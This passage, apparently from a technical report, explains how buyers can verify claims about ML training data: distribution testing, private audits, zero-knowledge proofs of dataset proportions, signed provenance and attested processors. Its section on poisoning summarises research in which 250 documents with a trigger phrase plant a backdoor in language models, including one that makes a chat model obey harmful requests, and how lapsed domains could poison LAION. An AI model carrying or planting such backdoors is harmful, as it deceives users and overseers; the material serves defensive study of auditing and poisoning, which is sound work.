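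They point out that the limit applies to proving that two distributions are the same, and that proving a difference is much easier. Suppose a rival company wants to convince the hospital that the seller's published training mix doesn't match its patients. The hospital secretly flips a coin, draws a case from its own patients or from the seller's mix, and asks the rival which it was. With the two mixes of body parts above, the rival should say "patients" for hips and "seller" for wrists and ankles. It will be right with probability

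$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8 = 65\%.$$

In general, the best possible rate is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions. If they were identical, the rival could only guess and would be right half the time. If the hospital plays 130 rounds and accepts when the rival gets at least 75 right, it makes a mistake less than 5% of the time in either case. It uses about 65 of its own cases, which doesn't depend on $N$.

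A prover can show that two distributions differ by telling their samples apart. Failing to tell them apart doesn't show that the distributions are the same, because the prover may be pretending to fail.

Canonne and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version, and a February 2026 revision extends the method to proving that $D$ is far from any efficiently learnable property. In *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS* (Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum, 2025), the prover doesn't need to know the whole distribution either. If the verifier has $t$ samples, the prover needs about $N/t$ samples to prove that $D$ is far from uniform, ignoring accuracy and logarithmic factors. For $N = 10^{12}$, the verifier could use 10,000 samples and the prover 100 million.

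### Asking for a case of one of two types

A verifier can also do better if it isn't limited to drawing random samples from $D$. *Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles*, by Biswas, Bun and colleagues, lets the verifier name two values and receive a random sample from $D$ restricted to those two. If one value is twice as common as the other, it comes up two times in three on average, so the verifier can estimate the ratio of their probabilities from a few such queries.

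The ratios between probabilities don't determine how common any value is. Every ratio is 1 whether a thousand values are equally likely or a million are. A prover could therefore multiply or divide all the probabilities by the same factor without changing the ratios. To prevent this, the verifier needs the actual probability of at least one value, which it can work out if it knows how many values are about equally common.

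Suppose there are a million possible types, and the prover claims that only 1,000 of them occur, all equally often. The verifier mixes the type of one real case with 100 types picked at random from the full list, and asks the prover to identify the real one. If the claim is true, probably none of the random types occur, so the prover can answer. If 100,000 types occur, about ten of the random types will be among them, and the prover can pick the right one only about one time in eleven.

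Suppose the prover claims that 100,000 types occur, when only 1,000 do. The verifier sends 50 random types and asks for one that occurs. If the claim were true, about five of the 50 would occur. In fact, probably none do, and if the prover names one anyway, the verifier can expose the false answer with a few queries.

With these tests, Biswas and colleagues can verify any label-invariant property using a number of queries and samples that grows only as a power of $\log N$, although the messages still grow as $\sqrt{N}$. Without a prover, some of these properties require at least about $N^{1/3}$ such queries. At practical sizes, the advantage depends on the power of the logarithm. For $N = 10^{12}$, $N^{1/3}$ is 10,000, while the cube of the base-2 logarithm is about 63,000.

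It is also unclear how a hospital would answer these queries about future patients. It could search a large archive for cases of the two types, but a hospital with such an archive might have enough samples for the ordinary protocol.

### Hiding the verifier's samples

The hospital's samples are also patient records, and in several of these protocols it sends them to a seller it doesn't trust. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) studies how to avoid exposing them. A protocol is differentially private with parameter $\alpha$ if adding or removing one sample changes the probability of any set of possible exchanges by a factor of at most $e^\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.1. A looser definition allows a small additional difference in probability.

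The verifier can send only random bits and keep its samples to itself. Then only its decision to accept or reject can reveal anything about the samples, and the verifier can add random noise to the counts on which it bases that decision. For label-invariant properties, Du and colleagues need about $(N/\alpha)^{2/3}$ samples under the looser definition. With $N$ = 1 million case types, that is 10,000 samples for $\alpha = 1$ and 46,000 for $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 1,000 without privacy.

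They also show that when privacy is strong, the verifier no longer benefits from using secret samples or coin flips in its message. If $\alpha$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$ for $s$ samples, any private protocol with one message each way can be replaced by one that uses about the same number of samples and in which the verifier sends only random bits. When privacy is very weak, keeping the samples or coin flips secret reduces the number of samples needed.

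For some properties, the seller can send a single message that is much shorter than a full table. Suppose it claims that the scanner model and the diagnosis are independent. This can matter because, if most fractures came from one scanner, a model could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the fracture. With 50 scanners and 50 diagnoses, the seller sends 50 probabilities for each field instead of one for each of the 2,500 combinations. The hospital multiplies them to get $Q$ and runs a private identity test. If the two fields are far from independent, every such product is far from $D$, so the test will probably reject whatever probabilities the seller sends. The test still needs a number of samples proportional to $\sqrt{N}$.

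An earlier version of the paper also claimed a private form of the hash-tree protocol, but Du and colleagues withdrew that claim in November 2026. In that protocol, the verifier asks for the committed probability of each case type in its sample, and these questions reveal the sample.

### Images and text

$N$ is small for the coded case types but enormous for the X-rays themselves. There are about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ possible images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades of grey, so $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{1{,}200{,}000}$. The hospital will never see two identical X-rays from different patients, so it has no matches to count. Even for a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N$ is about $10^{470}$.

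Herman and Rothblum's 2024 and 2025 protocols partly avoid this problem. If at most $M$ different values occur, the resources the protocols need depend mainly on $M$ instead of $N$. For example, if $D$ is the distribution of a random record from the seller's fixed collection of 100,000 X-rays, then $M$ is 100,000 and $\sqrt{M}$ is about 316. But the resources needed also grow with a power of the number of bits in one value, which is eight million for the image above.

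Requiring high accuracy can cancel the saving here too. The formula gives about 32,000 records for $\rho = 0.1$ and about 126,000 for $\rho = 0.05$, which is more than the whole collection. The limit on the number of values must also hold when the seller is dishonest, and the hospital needs someone it trusts to draw the records at random. The number of values has no such limit for future patients, because almost every X-ray will be new.

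The hospital can return to coded case types, but this weakens the claim. Replacing images with codes can reduce the distance between two distributions but cannot increase it. A difference between the code distributions therefore shows that the image distributions differ too. But even if the code distributions match, the images may differ in anything the codes leave out, such as contrast settings or how often growth plates are visible.

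A claim about a single event, such as a model's error on a random patient, doesn't have this problem. If the labels are correct, 385 X-rays are enough to estimate the model's loss to within five percentage points, no matter how many images are possible.

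## Proving what a private training set contains

Suppose a seller claims that half of the X-rays in its training set show women. This claim is about a fixed list of records, so the seller can count the women on the list and prove the count, and the buyer needs no samples from the population distribution $D$. The buyer would need samples to check a claim about $D$ itself, such as that half of the country's fracture patients are women.

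For a dataset $S$ of $n$ records, a commitment $c_S$ and a required range from $a$ to $b$, the relation is

$$c_S = H(S, r) \quad \text{and} \quad a \le \frac{|\{i : \text{sex}_i = \text{female}\}|}{n} \le b.$$

The proof of training must use the same $c_S$. Otherwise the seller could prove that one dataset is balanced and train the model on another.

Either claim can be true without the other. A seller that collected most of its X-rays at military hospitals might have only 20% women in its training set, even if women make up half of $D$. A seller may also create a mismatch deliberately, for example by including extra X-rays of children so that the model learns to recognise growth plates.

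### Laws that ask for representative data

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices.

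These rules do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. A fracture classifier would probably count as a medical device and get the later date. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters because a seller can't prove an ethnic group's share of the training set without recording each patient's ethnicity.

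*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) notes that the draft of the act and a similar American bill specified no technical way to verify compliance. A proof also needs exact values for $a$ and $b$, so someone has to decide what share of women is representative enough.

### Inferring proportions from the weights

Duddu and colleagues compared three ways to check a proportion in a training set. The one that needs the least computation uses only the model's weights, which the seller gives to the verifier. Weights carry traces of the training data, and earlier researchers had shown that an attacker can use those traces to guess, for instance, whether a training set was 50% or 80% male. Duddu and colleagues had the verifier use the same attack to check the proportion.

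The verifier needs its own data from the same population. It draws many training sets from this data, with different shares of women, and trains a "shadow model" on each. It then trains a second classifier to predict, from the weights in a model's first layer, whether that model's training set had the required share, and runs this classifier on the seller's model. For X-rays, training 1,000 shadow models and ten of these classifiers took about six hours on one graphics processor, and the verifier can reuse the test for every seller. A regulator might have suitable data, but a hospital with enough data to train realistic shadow models might not need to buy a model.

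The experiments used three kinds of data. One model predicted a patient's age group from X-rays of hands. Another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. A third used a network of citations between computer science papers to predict each paper's subject, and the property to verify was the average number of links per paper. The test often failed to distinguish neighbouring values of a property, so in most cases Duddu and colleagues had it accept a range, such as 40–60% women.

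The verifier can make the test stricter or more lenient. The table's third column applies when the test is set to accept 5% of models with the wrong property, and the fourth when it is set to reject 5% of models with the right one.

| Training data | Required property | Right property, but rejected | Wrong property, but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 20–40% women | 1% | 0% |
| Hand X-rays | 40–60% women | 47% | 35% |
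| Hand X-rays | 50–70% women | 61% | 28% |
| Census records | No women | 0% | 0% |
| Census records | 40–60% women | 87% | 77% |
| Census records | 40–60% white people | 90% | 85% |
| Citation network | 11–13 links per paper | 39% | 32% |
| Citation network | 15–17 links per paper | 0% | 0% |

The test works best on heavily skewed datasets and worst on balanced ones, which buyers and regulators are likely to ask for. On balanced census records, it does barely better than accepting 5% of models at random, which would reject 95% of those with the right property.

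A dishonest seller can also alter the weights. Duddu and colleagues simulated a seller who trains an imitation of the verifier's classifier and uses it to find small changes to the first layer that should let the model pass the test. The seller then retrains the other layers to recover any lost accuracy. Every altered model passed when the required share of women in the X-rays was 60–80% or 40–60%. Accuracy stayed at 78% for the first range but fell to 70% for the second.

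The verifier can respond by training its classifier on altered models as well. With this change, almost no altered X-ray models passed the test at most required shares, but a quarter still passed when the required share was 50–70% women. On the census data, up to 35% of altered models passed. Duddu and colleagues consider the improved test robust, which seems generous given these figures.

### Counting and retraining on split data

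A second method gives exact answers. The seller splits every number in its dataset into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of two servers run by different companies. Suppose that 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man, that the dataset has three records, and that all arithmetic is modulo 100:

| Record | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
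| Second | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| Third | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Sum | 2 | 30 | 72 |

Neither server learns anything from its own column, but 30 and 72 add up to 102, which reduces to 2, the number of women. The servers compare the count with the required proportion without revealing the count, then train the model again on the same split data. They send their parts of the results to the verifier, who adds them up. Because the servers do the training themselves, the seller can't use one dataset for the count and another for the model.

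The seller and the verifier could run the same protocol without the servers, but then the seller could change the outcome. Suppose each side holds one bit and the outcome is their sum modulo 2, where 1 means pass and 0 means fail. A seller who knows that its data will fail can flip its bit to turn the failure into a pass. Stronger protocols prevent this but need far more computation. Duddu and colleagues instead assume that both servers follow the protocol and don't share what they receive.

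Checking the proportion required only about 10 megabytes of communication. Retraining took 18 to 35 minutes and required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, even though the networks were small. The X-ray model, for example, was a three-layer network on top of a ready-made one that extracts image features.

The verifier can run the test that needs less computation first and use the exact check only for sellers who fail and appeal. It can then set the first test to accept only 5% of models with the wrong share, because the appeal ensures that no honest seller fails in the end. At this setting, 47% of honest sellers would have to appeal for balanced X-rays, which saves about half of the exact checks, compared with 87% for balanced census records.

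The verifier can also set the test so that it rejects few honest sellers, and then spot-check those who pass. If 100 sellers pass and 20 of them shouldn't have, exact checks on a random 50 will catch about 10 of the 20.

### Committing first and answering questions later

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented ZkAudit, which replaces the servers with zero-knowledge proofs and also hides the weights. The seller first commits to its records and its trained weights, and publishes a proof of training. Public random numbers fix the order of the training examples, so the seller can't choose it. An auditor can then send any function $F$, and the seller returns the result $y$ with a proof that

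$$c_S = H(S, r), \quad c_M = H(M, r') \quad \text{and} \quad y = F(S, M).$$

The seller commits to the dataset before it sees $F$, so it can't tailor the data to a question it didn't expect. Anyone can check the proof later, so one answer can serve many buyers.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a copyright audit on 1,020 pictures of flowers. The audit extracts each picture's features and checks that no picture is too similar to a rights holder's work. It cost $108, or about 10.6 cents per picture. They give the same cost for a demographic audit, which works out each person's group and then computes statistics. At that price, auditing 100,000 X-rays would cost about $10,600. Counting a field that the seller has already recorded should cost much less.

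The proof reveals only the answer, but the answer can itself expose private data. Suppose an auditor asks how many women over 100 are in the dataset, and then how many of them have a hip fracture. If both answers are 1, the auditor has learned one patient's diagnosis. An auditor could even request a function that returns the whole dataset, so the seller must be able to refuse some requests.

Later work builds on this design. Balan and colleagues include such audits in their 2025 framework and name the AI Act as one reason for them. For *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) wrote software that builds existing proof systems into a company's process for developing models. They treat the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the company complies with the law. They also describe Arc, a system by Lycklama and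 colleagues that is up to 10,000 times faster than approaches with hash-based commitments. The proofs in *zkLLMPoT* cover only the model's outputs, so they can't show the share of women in the training data.

### Made-up records and false attributes

Duddu and colleagues consider a seller who submits a substitute for its real dataset. They don't regard this as a problem, because the servers train the model on the substitute, so the verifier still receives a model whose training data have the right proportion. But a hospital also wants the X-rays to come from patients, and a seller could pass the check with 50,000 software-generated images of men's hands and 50,000 of women's.

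The seller could copy one woman's X-ray 50,000 times. An auditor could ask for a proof that no image appears twice, but the seller could still produce one by changing one pixel in each copy. To rule out fabricated records, the hospital needs a signature from someone other than the seller.

The attributes may be false even if the images are real. Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 X-rays show women. The seller changes 20,000 entries from "male" to "female" and proves that exactly half of the records are marked "female". If the training program doesn't use the sex field, the weights don't change, and the proof of training is still valid. The test based on the weights might expose this lie, because it doesn't use the seller's entries, but its error rates are highest for balanced datasets.

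An auditor could instead choose a function that estimates each patient's sex from the image. If a network does this with 90% accuracy for both sexes, it will mark

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 34\%$$

of the patients as women, well short of the 50% that the seller claimed. The auditor can correct for the network's errors only if it knows how often they occur on this seller's images. A seller who knew the network in advance could also alter the images to fool it.

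A dataset can have the correct proportions and still mislead a model. For example, half the X-rays could be of women and half could show fractures, with every fracture in a woman. A model trained on them might learn to recognise women instead of fractures. The auditor can catch this by asking for the share of fractures within each sex, but with more attributes the groups soon become tiny. If there are a million case types, as in the previous section, 100,000 X-rays leave at least 90% of the types empty. The auditor therefore has to decide which combinations of attributes matter.

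### A few poisoned documents

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to make the model misbehave. A common form creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until it reads the trigger,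 then produces gibberish.

A hundred documents were too few for any of the models. With 250, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

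A change this small would not show up in any proportion that an auditor is likely to ask about.

Random sampling doesn't help much either. An auditor who inspects a random fraction $q$ of the documents misses all 250 with probability of about $(1 - q)^{250}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is 1.2%. The number of documents this represents depends on their average length, which the study doesn't give:

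| Assumed average length | Documents in total | Documents per poisoned one | Sample for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,680 tokens | 155 million | 620,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1,000 tokens | 260 million | 1 million | 3.1 million |

Here the number of poisoned documents is fixed, so their share shrinks as the dataset grows, and the required sample grows in proportion to the dataset. In the growth-plate example, the share of disputed cases was fixed, so the required sample didn't depend on the dataset's size.

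Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test medical images. If 250 poisoned X-rays were enough for the fracture classifier, they would make up 0.25% of the seller's data, and an auditor would have to inspect about 1,200 X-rays for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one.

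The backdoors in these experiments were simple, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Anthropic says in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The backdoors planted in initial training also didn't survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, but other researchers have found that backdoors can survive it in larger models.

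### Scanning every record

Once the seller has committed to the data, a proof can cover a test of every record, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on proportions or random samples. For example, the seller could prove that no document contains a long run of tokens to which a small language model assigns extremely low probability. This test should catch the random tokens in the main experiment.

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data. A cryptographic commitment gives an outside auditor the same advantage over a dishonest seller, because the auditor can keep the test secret until the data are fixed.

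At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving a full scan of a 260-billion-token text collection with a 32-billion-weight model would cost about $4 million. A much smaller model could recognise gibberish for far less.

The test will also flag some harmless documents. If it flags 0.1% of 155 million documents, that is 155,000, far more than the auditor would want to read. But the seller can delete every flagged document, commit to the remaining text, train on it and prove that none of it fails the test.

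A scan finds only the kinds of poison that its designer can describe to a program, so it would miss growth plates labeled "fracture". In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Each poisoned document was ordinary text that continued in German translation after the trigger, so a test for gibberish would probably miss it. They also cite a 2025 attack by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model how to respond to particular prompts without including them in the training data, so a search for those prompts would find nothing.

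## Proving where data came from

Inspecting the training set may not reveal whether an X-ray came from a real patient or is a well-made fake. The clinic that took a real X-ray knows it is genuine and can sign it. If the seller proves that it trained only on signed X-rays, the hospital no longer has to trust the seller about where they came from.

### From a signature to a model

The clinic holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key includes a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose $N = 33$. To sign a record, the clinic hashes it to a number, say 4, and uses the primes 3 and 11 to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The signature is 16, because $16^3 = 4{,}096 = 124 \times 33 + 4$. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such cube roots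 without the primes when $N$ has hundreds of digits. If the seller alters the record, its hash changes and the old signature fails.

The signature has to cover the label as well as the image, or the seller could attach a false label to a genuine X-ray. Let $u_i$ be the $i$th X-ray with its label, $\sigma_i$ its signature, and $A$ a public list of approved keys. The seller commits to the dataset and proves that

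$$c_S = H(u_1, \dots, u_n, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(k_i, u_i, \sigma_i) = 1 \text{ with } k_i \in A, \text{ for every } i.$$

The public values are $c_S$ and $A$. The records, the signatures, the random string $r$ and the keys $k_i$ stay hidden, so the buyer learns that approved clinics signed every record but not which clinic signed each one. A proof of training under the same $c_S$ then links the signed records to the weights.

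The program should also check that no record appears twice. In the previous section, a seller could get around such a check by changing one pixel in each copy of an X-ray, but here that change would invalidate the signature.

If a clinic signs each of its 100,000 records, the proof must include 100,000 signature checks. The clinic can instead build a Merkle tree from the records and sign only the root, which leaves one signature to check.

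Signatures add information that doesn't come from the seller, so the two-worlds argument can fail. But it fails only if the signer would sign something different when the truth is different. If the clinic's radiologist would sign "fracture" for a growth plate as readily as for a real fracture, the seller can present the same signatures in both worlds.

### Institutions

In OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a data scientist joins a network in which 635 owners claim to have data on breast cancer. Each charges $10 a day to let her train a model on data she can't see. Forty of them are well-known hospitals, which can prove their identity with a signature and have a reputation to protect, so she can put their keys on her approved list. Some of the other 595 may have good data too, but she doesn't know them, and a signature wouldn't show that their data is real.

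She also has to know which key belongs to which hospital. On the web, companies called certificate authorities vouch for this by signing certificates that pair a name with a key. An authority can make a mistake or be hacked, as the Dutch authority DigiNotar was in 2011. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the response, Certificate Transparency. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, and nobody can delete an entry. The logs don't prevent false certificates, but a hospital can watch them for any certificate in its name that it didn't request. The paper proposes a similar log for signed machine-learning models.

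### Cameras and other sensors

A hospital guards its own key, but a camera's owner may want to misuse the key inside the camera. The buyer therefore has to trust the manufacturer to build a camera that signs only the photos it takes.

The main standard for signed photographs comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera attaches a manifest, a signed record that can contain the time, the place and a hash of the image. C2PA maintains a list of approved certificate authorities that all checking software must recognise. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that is based on the standard and supports two Canon camera models.

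C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the idea to datasets. A dataset stored in one file gets one manifest with the file's hash. A dataset of many images gets a top-level manifest that lists each image as an ingredient, and the images can keep their own camera signatures. The guidance also recommends signing the division into training and test data, because an attacker could poison a model by changing that division. It suggests that statistical analysis of the training and test data can prove that they represent the real world. The buyer needs its own samples for this, as with any claim about $D$, because signatures can't provide that evidence.

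A genuine camera can also photograph a misleading scene. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. The check wouldn't expose two actors staging a fight, and Sony states that its reports do not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true. Similarly, an X-ray machine with a signing key would sign an image of a plastic practice bone, or of one patient under another's name.

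### Websites

A seller might claim that it downloaded records from a hospital's website. The padlock in a browser shows the seller that it is connected to the real site, but the seller can't use the connection to prove to a buyer what the site sent. The site signs only the messages that set up the connection. After that, the site and the seller use a shared secret to compute a tag for each message, so the seller could compute a valid tag for a message that the site never sent.

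As a simplified example, let the tag for a message $m$ be $7m + 30$ modulo 101, where 7 and 30 are the shared secret. The hospital's website reports 18 missed fractures, with the tag 55. A visitor who knows the secret can claim that the site reported 3 and attach the correct tag, 51.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a 2020 protocol by Fan Zhang and colleagues, prevent this by splitting the secret between the visitor and a verifier. The visitor might hold 3 and 10, and the verifier 4 and 20, so neither knows the sums, 7 and 30. Together they run the visitor's side of the connection through secure computation, and the website doesn't have to change anything. The visitor commits to the site's encrypted reply before learning enough of the secret to forge one. The visitor can then prove a statement about the reply in zero knowledge, such as that the reported number is below 20.

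The verifier has to take part while the connection is open. Someone who buys the data later must trust whoever acted as verifier, because a visitor and a verifier who collude can reconstruct the secret and forge any reply. The buyer must also trust the website to publish correct data.

Many image datasets collected from the web are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, and the images may have changed since the curator made the list. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domain names to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. By comparison, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their language models with 250 documents.

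The curator can prevent later substitutions by publishing a hash next to each address, and C2PA provides a format for such lists. Users then discard any file that doesn't match, including harmless files that a website has resized or saved again. They still keep any file that was already poisoned when the curator hashed it. One of C2PA's examples uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers published a collision in 2017. An attacker who supplies a file could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same SHA-1 hash.

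### Attested processors

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor then signs a statement that contains a hash of the program, using a key that the manufacturer certifies. Such a processor could check the signatures on the seller's records, train the model and sign a statement that it did both, so the buyer wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

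Using an enclave adds much less computation than a proof. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) put the software that instruments training and selects the examples inside an enclave, and running time rose by 3% to 6%.

The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, which the seller has. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such processors, and *ZKPROV* cites leaks through side effects of a computation as a reason to use zero-knowledge proofs instead. A seller who extracted the signing key could forge statements about any program. Even a flawless enclave cannot determine on its own how the records were created, so it still needs signatures from the clinics.

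### Linking signed data to the weights

In *ZKPROV*, the trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs the root of a tree built from a dataset, along with a description of the dataset's contents. The provider fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model on the dataset. With each answer, the provider proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on a dataset.

The proof is also meant to tie the dataset to the weights. For each layer of the model, the provider commits to the change in the weights, $\Delta$, and to a binding value,

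$$B = \Delta \cdot v,$$

where $v$ is a list of random-looking numbers derived from the random strings in the provider's commitments to the signature and the dataset's description. The provider proves that $\Delta$ is the difference between the new and old weights, and that it calculated $B$ correctly.

Suppose $v = (3, 5)$ and training on the signed dataset changes two weights by $(2, -1)$, so $B = 6 - 5 = 1$. If the provider trained on something else and the change was $(4, 7)$, then $B = 12 + 35 = 47$. Both proofs are valid, because the relation doesn't include the training steps and accepts any $\Delta$ with a correctly calculated $B$. The soundness theorem counts an attack as successful only if the proof contains a signature on a dataset that the authority never signed.

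The proof also includes a hash of the question and the answer, but it doesn't show that the model produced the answer. A provider could therefore obtain a signed hospital dataset, never use it, and attach valid proofs to answers from any model. *ZKPROV* proposes adding proofs of training and inference in future work, which would show that the model was trained on the dataset and that it produced the answer.

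The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights, and about 1,000 biomedical questions from the PubMedQA collection, 800 of them for training. On a laptop, proving took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32. These figures are doubtful because the same paper gives 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems, and because the times for one, two and three datasets match those for 8, 16 and 32 layers to a hundredth of a millisecond.

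Akgül and colleagues prove the training steps. They reduce the work by using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, one of the settings they tested, the addition has only $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights.

For each step, the trainer proves that the chosen examples belong to the committed dataset and that the update follows the stated rule, within a limit on rounding error. The proof also covers hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the trainer can't skip or reorder steps. A further proof confirms that all the step proofs are valid, and the buyer checks only that one. When Akgül and colleagues changed the size of some updates, the proofs failed.

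With texts of 2,048 tokens, proving each step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four graphics processors. One pass through a dataset of 200,000 instruction-response pairs, at 64 pairs per step, takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8 if the proofs run one after another. The final proof is about 4 MB and takes 0.18 seconds to check. The approximations raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. The description of the experiments omits the base model's name and size, so these times are hard to compare with those of other systems.

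The committed dataset includes a source and a licence for each example, and the trainer can prove that it stayed within a quota, such as 600 medical examples per pass. But the trainer fills in the sources, and the relation doesn't check for signatures from those sources. A trainer could make up an X-ray report and record a hospital as its source.

| What the buyer wants to know | *ZKPROV* | Akgül and colleagues |
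|---|---|---|
| Did an outside authority sign the dataset? | Proved | Not proved |
| Did the training use the committed dataset? | Not proved | Proved |
| Did the trained model give this answer? | Not proved | Not proved |
| Proving time | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per answer, or 122 seconds | 17 to 31 seconds per training step |

A trainer could combine the two systems. Akgül and colleagues' proof already shows that each chosen example belongs to the dataset tree, so the trainer could add a proof that an approved hospital signed the tree's root. But both systems start from an existing model, so the combined proof would not cover the data used to train that model. A backdoor in the base model might survive fine-tuning on authentic records.

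In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that verified the whole path from raw data to a model's answer. Allen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that work on proofs of training was still beginning to produce prototypes.

### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Photographers requested a certificate online and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon suspended the service nine days later, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported.

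Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a flaw that let him get his camera to sign a picture taken with a different camera, which had no certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The buyer's assumption about the manufacturer was wrong because the camera signed pictures it hadn't taken, even though nobody had broken the signature method or stolen a key.

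The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to new users. Cameras that already had one could keep signing photos until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service. Later in September, Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof of origin too.

Even this didn't stop software from accepting the fake, because the available checking tools didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack switched the check on, they rejected his images. He asked the developers of one tool to turn it on by default. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

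Revocation is harder to apply to a hidden dataset. Suppose that 2,000 of a seller's 100,000 records rely on certificates like these, and that the seller made its proof before the revocation. The proof remains mathematically valid, because its list $A$ still contains the old keys. It also hides which keys the seller used, so the buyer can't tell whether the revocation affects the model. The buyer should ask for a new proof, under the same commitment $c_S$, that

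$$k_i \in A \text{ and } k_i \notin R \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $R$ is the current list of revoked keys. If the seller can't provide one, it has to remove the 2,000 records and train the model again.

Revoking a key doesn't have to invalidate everything it signed. C2PA uses trusted timestamps, which a separate authority signs. If a thief steals a clinic's key on 1 June, buyers can still accept records with earlier timestamps. Timestamps wouldn't have kept the Nikon photographs valid, because the flaw was present from the first day.

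Credentials do leak. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 finding of 1,681 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The tokens could have let attackers upload files under other people's names. A quota for each source limits the harm. If the proof shows that no clinic supplied more than 5% of the 100,000 X-rays, a thief with one clinic's key can insert at most 5,000 fakes. But if 250 poisoned X-rays are enough to plant a backdoor, this quota would not prevent it.

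### Edited images

Training software usually shrinks X-rays before passing them to the model, and the clinic's signature doesn't match the smaller image. Balan and colleagues point out that any cropping, resizing or filtering invalidates a signature in this way. Editing software that supports C2PA can sign the new version, but then the buyer has to trust the software, and anyone who compromised it could sign any image.

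The seller can avoid this by proving that the edit was a permitted one. For a hidden original $z$ with signature $\sigma$ from an approved key $k$, and a smaller image $z'$ in the training set, the relation includes

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k, z, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad z' = \mathrm{Shrink}(z).$$

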